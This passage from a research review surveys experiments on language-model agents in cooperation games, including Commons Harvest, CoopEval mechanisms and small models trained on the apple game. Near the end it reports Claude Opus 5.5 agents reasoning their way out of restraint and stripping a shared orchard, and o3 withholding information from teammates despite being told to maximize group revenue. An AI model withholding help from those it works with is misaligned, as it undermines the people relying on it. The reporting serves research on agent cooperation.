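Members of the Bogotá group tested communication in Commons Harvest itself. The 2025 study by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, each with and without messages. The people played by keyboard and, like the agents, saw only the part of the map around them. They were told to collect as many apples as possible, and they knew that regrowth depended on the apples left on a tree and that taking the last one killed it. The agents still used the Smallville architecture, but a program now drew their view as a map in text characters and summarized it in sentences.

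Every game included a bot that harvested without restraint. The researchers also removed apples at random one, two or three times per game. Each time, every apple on a tree with more than one had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being removed. These combinations made nine levels of disruption. Ignoring regrowth, picking and the exemption for single apples, the mildest level would leave about 70% of the apples and the harshest about 3%.

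Both populations played the nine levels in a fixed order, from mildest to harshest, so that they could learn along the way. After each level, the agents answered 20 questions about what had happened and carried the lessons into the next level. In the groups that could communicate, people could send voice messages of up to ten seconds, and agents could send up to 50 words per turn.

#### The resilience score

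The score comes from the 2024 paper by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues on cooperative resilience, a group's ability to protect its joint welfare when something goes wrong. For the comparison with humans, the score combined four measures: the number of apples on the map, the number of living trees, how equally the players shared the harvest, and how long they waited between apples. The method compares each measure with a baseline, first while conditions worsen and then during the recovery. As in the earlier method, a score of 1 means the group matched the baseline.

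(The formula in the 2025 paper appears to lack a division by time. As printed, a group that exactly matched the baseline would usually score far above 1.)

The score is the harmonic mean of the four results, so a single bad result lowers it sharply. If three results are 1 and the fourth is 0.25, the score is 0.57, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.81. A group therefore can't make up for dead trees by sharing the remaining apples fairly.

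The 2025 study used one baseline for all four groups, taken from the middle of their results, rather than comparing each group with its own undisturbed play, as in 2024. This makes the groups comparable but mixes ordinary skill with resilience, because a group that always keeps more trees alive will score higher even if disruptions hurt it just as much as they hurt the others.

#### What the comparison found

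Humans scored higher than the agents at all nine levels, with or without messages, and their scores stayed high as conditions got worse. Messages helped them only a little. Without messages, the agents' scores fell sharply from level to level, even though they carried lessons forward. With messages, the agents scored higher at every level and held up well at several intermediate ones, but their scores still dropped when removals were both frequent and severe.

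Humans and agents took apples at similar rates, but the humans finished with more apples and more living trees. The researchers suggested that humans leave the last apples on a tree while agents tend to eat them. This fits the results and what good play in this game requires, but the researchers offered it only as a plausible explanation. They didn't report how often each group took a last apple, which a version of the 2024 last-apple indicator could have measured.

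A longer game gives the suggestion some support. The researchers ran it for 1,000 steps, four times the original length, with slower regrowth and only human players, because the agents had regularly exhausted the apples before step 250. Apples fell to about a quarter of capacity, but about 60% of the trees survived, which the researchers interpreted as people keeping at least one apple on each tree. People evidently did this often, but not always, since the other trees died.

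The messages mostly described what the sender could see. Humans asked more questions than agents did, and agents spent more of their messages describing their own plans. Both groups rarely proposed a joint strategy, made agreements or discussed them. The agents therefore probably benefited from sharing information, which made up for their limited view of the map. The other half of the proposed communication module, negotiating agreements and holding agents to them, was hardly tested.

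Equality fell slightly when players could communicate, which the researchers thought was probably because the players kept the bot away from the apples. If so, equality is an odd measure for this game, because a group scores lower for defending its trees from the bot.

The later results can't be compared with the rewards reported in 2024. The earlier agents ran mostly on GPT-3.5, received no messages and faced no random removals, and the main measure was how much each agent ate. A group could score well on resilience by leaving apples on the trees and still earn little reward. But the later results do provide evidence, missing from the first study, that people with the same kind of limited view can keep most of the trees alive.

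### Rules, reputation and contracts

The best evidence on the constitution and the reputation system comes from much simpler games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas and measured how much they cooperated under different mechanisms. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each was told to maximize its own points and was not given a cooperative personality, so the study tested whether a mechanism could make cooperation the way to earn more points.

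In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets none. The Public Goods game gives three players a similar choice. In the Trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other, which drives both towards $2.

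The researchers added four mechanisms to these games:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember recent rounds.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but players see a record of what their new partner did before. In a second version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players may hand their decision to a mediator, whose plan is public and depends on who else has done so.
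- **Contracts:** players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract can remove the dilemma. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give that player 2 points, even a purely selfish player should cooperate. Whatever the other player does, cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1. In the experiment, the models wrote the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves, then voted on which to use.

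Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that players get 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. They also simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earned the most. In this simulation, successful models become more common, but the models don't learn.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection for high earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
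| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Selection slightly increased defection because it removed the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection reduced defection because models that did not take advantage of the mechanism earned less and became rarer.

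Reputation was the weakest mechanism, and more information made it less effective. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. This is discouraging for the reputation system that Mosquera and colleagues proposed, but their design was different. They wanted a language model to condense each agent's conduct into one score, which might be easier to use than a list of past moves. Their agents would also have stayed with the same partners for the whole game, which is closer to repetition.

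The success of contracts in CoopEval is more encouraging for a constitution with penalties, but it depended on payments that took effect automatically. A promise to leave a tree alone would be as binding only if the game's program could detect a breach and take points from the offender.

The models in CoopEval also knew the payoff of every combination of moves, while those in Commons Harvest had to find out which actions helped the group and had trouble doing so. CoopEval scores measure how much of the gain from cooperation a group captured in games with known payoffs, so a score of 0.80 can't be converted into a number of apples collected in Commons Harvest.

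### Training on the apple game

All the agents in the 2024 study learned only through their prompts and memories. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, instead trained models on the game. These models had 2 to 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They chose from a menu of essentially the same actions that Mosquera and colleagues used, such as going to a position or immobilizing a player. Code removed options that couldn't work at that moment, so an agent that saw no apple couldn't choose to eat one.

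Each agent had its own small set of trainable weights, added to a shared model. In each round of training, the seven agents played four games, and the program compared the total number of apples they ate in each game with the average across the four. If the totals were 70, 80, 90 and 100, the average would be 85, and training would make the choices from the last two games more likely and those from the first two less likely. Every agent received credit for the team's total, regardless of which agents ate the apples.

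With raw movement commands, the untrained models ate no apples. With the menu, one of them, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, ate about 77 per game before training and about 98 after, so most of the improvement came from the menu.

Training had a much larger effect on the trees. The untrained agents had killed all six by about step 200, while the trained agents still had about 2.5 alive, on average, when the game ended at step 400. Roughly two agents harvested while the other five waited. The surviving trees added little to the apple total because the game ended before they could produce many more. In a longer game, the gap in apples would probably have widened.

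Mao and Perrault concluded that reward alone is an unreliable sign of cooperation. In one version of Overcooked, a trained pair delivered many soups, but one cook did nearly all the work while the other mostly waited. Per capita reward, the main measure in the 2024 study, could hide this pattern or the opposite one, in which agents cooperate but earn little reward.

The trained agents' restraint is less impressive as a solution to a social dilemma because their training removed the conflict between individual and group interest that makes Commons Harvest a dilemma. Each agent was rewarded for the team's total, so it gave nothing up by waiting. The agents also played only with teammates they had trained with, and the early Melting Pot results showed that learners trained on group reward can do badly with unfamiliar agents.

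The experiment shows that even small models can learn to preserve trees when they get enough practice and a reason to do so. Mao and Perrault said the results cannot be compared directly with the numbers in the 2024 study, because the number of agents, the length of the games and the measures differ.

### Newer models in an unfamiliar orchard

A newer model without this training might still do better than GPT-4. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in a modified Commons Harvest. They cited the Bogotá study among the work closest to theirs. In their version, apples come in different colours and ripen over time, and hidden rules set how many points each kind is worth and how quickly it grows back. Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. They keep notes between trials but can't send messages.

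The new study hides some rules from its agents, but its prompt states the most important one, that a patch eaten bare never recovers. It also says that apples grow back much faster when several remain nearby. The 2024 agents had to infer that a bare patch never recovers, and their prompt said that regrowth depended on the number of apples nearby, but not that more apples made it faster. Not knowing how patches die may have hurt those agents, but being told wasn't enough in the new study, where every team ate its orchard bare in every trial.

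Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept their orchards alive much longer than the other teams did, because the agents worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow. Their best result came in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of them wrote in their notes that restraint wasn't worthwhile because their teammates would strip the patches anyway. Those teammates were copies of the same model, so the agents were all capable of waiting but had persuaded themselves not to.

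Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one game. Claude Opus 5.5 lost its advantage, and the orchard died about as fast as it did with the less restrained models alone. "Apples held back mostly go to others," Claude wrote in one note. The prompt told it to count only its own points, so this reasoning was rational. One player can't replace the apples that four others eat, but it can do extra cleaning in Clean Up. In the researchers' version of that game, one Claude agent kept the river clean enough for everyone, though its own return suffered.

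These results come from only three maps per model and measure points per agent and how long the orchard lasted. They show that newer models can still destroy a shared resource when each acts in its own interest and they can't make agreements. The newer models also chose one step at a time, while the 2024 agents chose whole journeys, so the study doesn't show how much better Claude Opus 5.5 would have done than GPT-4 in the original game.

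Agreements also depend on players' ability to persuade one another and enforce norms. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) reported that agents in a 2024 contest were weak at both when they met unfamiliar partners. The contest was entirely in text, with scenarios such as haggling and labour disputes, and scored agents on achieving mutual gains.

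### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found that cooperation can fail even without a social dilemma. They gave ten agents running the same model tasks that required information held by the others. Sharing information carried no penalty, the sender kept a copy, and the agents were told to maximize the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group performance, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79%.

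To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% when a program answered every request, showing that it could ask for information and complete tasks. It reached 15% when a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, mainly because it withheld information or sent it too late.

General ability didn't predict performance across the eight models tested, although eight is too few to rule out a connection. The experiment also measured completed tasks, in a game with no apples to conserve and nobody to attack. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a model able to cooperate will do so when told to.

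The method could help explain the 2024 results, where an agent that ate a last apple might have been greedy or unaware that it was the last. Yadav and colleagues found that the two kinds of failure needed different remedies. Step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the performance of models that struggled to carry out the task, while a small bonus for sharing helped models that had withheld information.
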